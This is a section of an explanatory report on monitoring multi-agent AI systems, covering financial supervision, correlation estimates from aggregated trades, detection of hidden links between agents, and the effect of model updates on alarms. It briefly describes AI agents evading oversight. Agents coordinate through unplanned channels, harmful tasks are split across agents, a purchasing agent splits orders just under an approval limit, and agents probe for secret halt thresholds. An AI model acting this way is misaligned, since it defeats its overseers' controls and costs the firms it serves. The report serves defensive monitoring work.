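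This example assumes that the provider can recognise a failed task, which is often difficult. The provider may see an agent's instruction to issue a refund without learning whether the customer was entitled to it. The provider also has no data on rival providers' models or on copies of its own model that customers run on their own machines. If two customers' agents negotiate with each other, the provider may see two apparently unrelated sets of requests.

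Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitoring agents individually can also fail when someone divides a harmful task among several of them. To detect this, a provider would have to analyse related agents together, which requires more access to customers' data.

Providers also publish little that would help customers judge these risks. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent test in developers' published safety documentation, apart from some basic ones for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

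### What a public supervisor can see

Financial supervisors have begun to monitor AI, but mainly how widely firms use it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of national financial authorities, with 28 responses covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, but only a few collected data on whether AI makes markets move together. Some of those few only asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which records firms' opinions rather than their behaviour.

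Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Annual data can show a slow increase in dependence on one provider, but it can't warn of a crash that develops within minutes.

The Financial Stability Board proposes measuring dependence on outside AI providers with indicators of criticality (how important a service is to a firm's operations), concentration (how many firms rely on the same provider) and substitutability (how easily firms could switch). It also encourages authorities to share data and to combine direct indicators with indirect ones, such as job advertisements and patents. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed a wide range of firms in 2024. The Board also cites the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which said in April 2025 that monitoring of AI risks must be flexible and forward-looking.

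Even a simple measure such as provider concentration depends on how firms classify their models. The Board found that some firms count an outside model they have modified as their own, while others count it as the provider's. Suppose 60% of firms use provider A and 40% use provider B. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared shares, is then 0.52. If half of A's customers report a modified model as their own, A's measured share falls to 30%. Counting each of those models as a separate tiny provider lowers measured concentration to about 0.25, although every firm still depends on A or B.

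The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI and publishes results every two weeks, though it covers the largest financial firms unevenly. Adoption is a rough guide to risk in Kohli's simulated markets, where doubling the share of the market that agents manage raises the tail loss by about 39%.

Volatility is a worse indicator in these simulations. In one ten-year run, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. At that share, the tail loss from agents' trades averaged about 2.2%. A supervisor who monitored only volatility would have seen almost no change, and would need data on what the agents are doing together to detect the danger.

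### Estimating correlation from sums

Firms may refuse to share their clients' trades, but a supervisor can estimate the average correlation between agents from market-wide totals alone. Kohli proves this for agents whose trades are first put on a common scale. Each firm divides an agent's net trade for the day by the usual size of that agent's trades, so that the result, z, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The firms then add up z over all N agents to get a daily total, S. If ρ is the average pairwise correlation, the same reasoning as for summed errors gives

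average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

It follows that

ρ = (average of S² − N) ÷ (N(N − 1))

effective number of independent agents = N² ÷ (average of S²)

The following example has four agents, each from a different firm. A value of 1 means the agent bought its usual amount, and −1 means it sold that amount.

| Day | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Total S | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
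| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The supervisor receives only the totals. The average of S² is 6, so ρ is (6 − 4) ÷ 12, or about 0.17, and the effective number is 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7. The individual columns show that A and B always trade together and that every other pair is uncorrelated. The supervisor can't see this from the totals, which would give the same ρ and effective number if all six pairs had a correlation of 0.17.

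Firms can use a method called secure aggregation to calculate the totals without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose that on day 1 the firms behind A and B secretly agree on the number 7. A's firm adds 7 to its figure and reports 8, and B's firm subtracts 7 from its figure and reports −6. The two reports still add up to 2, but neither reveals a trade. In a full system, every pair of firms shares such a number, so nobody can work out the total for a smaller group.

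The overall total can still reveal what individual agents did. On day 1 it is 4, which is possible only if all four agents bought. Kohli therefore adds random noise to each total before its release. Because the supervisor knows the variance of the noise, it can subtract this variance from the average of S². If the noise has a variance of 2, the average over many days rises from 6 to about 8, and subtracting 2 brings it back to about 6.

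Noise large enough to hide one client has little effect on the estimate in a large population. In Kohli's simulation of five years of daily totals, the strictest privacy setting changed the estimated effective number by a median of 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. The number of days matters far more. Under Kohli's formula, the standard error is about 5% with 750 days of data and 18% with 60 days, even without added noise. The formula treats each day's total as unrelated to the last, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

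Acting on a single day's total is harder because the noise doesn't average out. Kohli used noisy totals to trigger the daily limit on agents' trades. With 100,000 clients and the strictest setting, noise triggered the limit on an additional 23% of days, and the reduction in tail loss fell from 41% to 24%. With a million clients or more, the limit worked about as well as with exact totals.

Correlation may not be the best use of this method. In Kohli's own test on 240 economies, the correlation between agents' trades had almost no predictive value. But firms can use the same method to add up their agents' trades in dollars, which would give a supervisor the trading data it needs for the fragility index. Both uses depend on honest reports, because the total won't show whether a firm has left out half of its agents.

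### Links missing from the design diagram

A design diagram shows the links engineers intended, but agents can create others while they run. Anderson describes how, in 2026, agents that developers had meant to work independently coordinated through unplanned channels. Any estimate of coupling based on the diagram would leave out such channels.

An operator can look for links missing from the register by putting an invented product name in one agent's files. If the name appears in the work of an agent that has no listed way to read those files, the register is incomplete. An invented name works better than a distinctive sentence because agents often rephrase what they read.

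Comparing the results of two search methods can give a rough estimate of how many links remain hidden. Suppose invented names reveal 40 links, timing analysis reveals 30, and 20 links appear in both lists. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The two lists together contain 50 different links, so about ten remain hidden. The true number of hidden links is probably higher, because a link that is hard to find with one method is often hard to find with the other.

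The Gradient Institute also recommends restricting agents' communication to monitored channels. This makes the register more reliable, but it prevents agents from using new services that might help with their work.

### Gaming and model updates

A measure can lose its meaning once agents or their owners have a reason to improve the score. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 to avoid a rule requiring approval for orders above $10,000. A monitor that counts large orders would show an improvement, although spending is the same and the company has lost its bulk discounts. Teams of agents can similarly lower their conflict rate by avoiding shared work.

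The Gradient Institute suggests that developers exclude monitoring scores from the rewards they use to train agents, and that platforms not reveal the exact levels that trigger an automatic halt. Secrecy may not last, though, because an agent that comes close to a limit often enough can work out where it is. It is safer to combine the monitoring score with a measure that is harder to manipulate, such as total spending or the amount of finished work.

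Model updates can make an alarm unreliable even if nobody tries to game it. Reid and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Suppose an operator sets an alarm at a level that readings exceed 1% of the time in ordinary operation, and those readings follow a normal distribution. If an update raises the average reading by one standard deviation, false alarms increase to about 9% of readings. If it lowers the average by the same amount, only about 0.04% of ordinary readings exceed the level, and the alarm may fail to go off during real trouble.

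The operator should record the model version with every action and recalculate alarm levels after each update. When an AI model classifies the errors, Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking its classifications against human judgements whenever the agents, their tasks or the network changes.

Frequent updates leave little time to collect new data. If a widely used model changes every three months, a supervisor has about 60 trading days of data for each version, which gives the standard error of 18%. An operator can collect data faster by planting the same set of faults in a test copy of the system before and after each update, because the copy can run hundreds of trials without waiting for real incidents.
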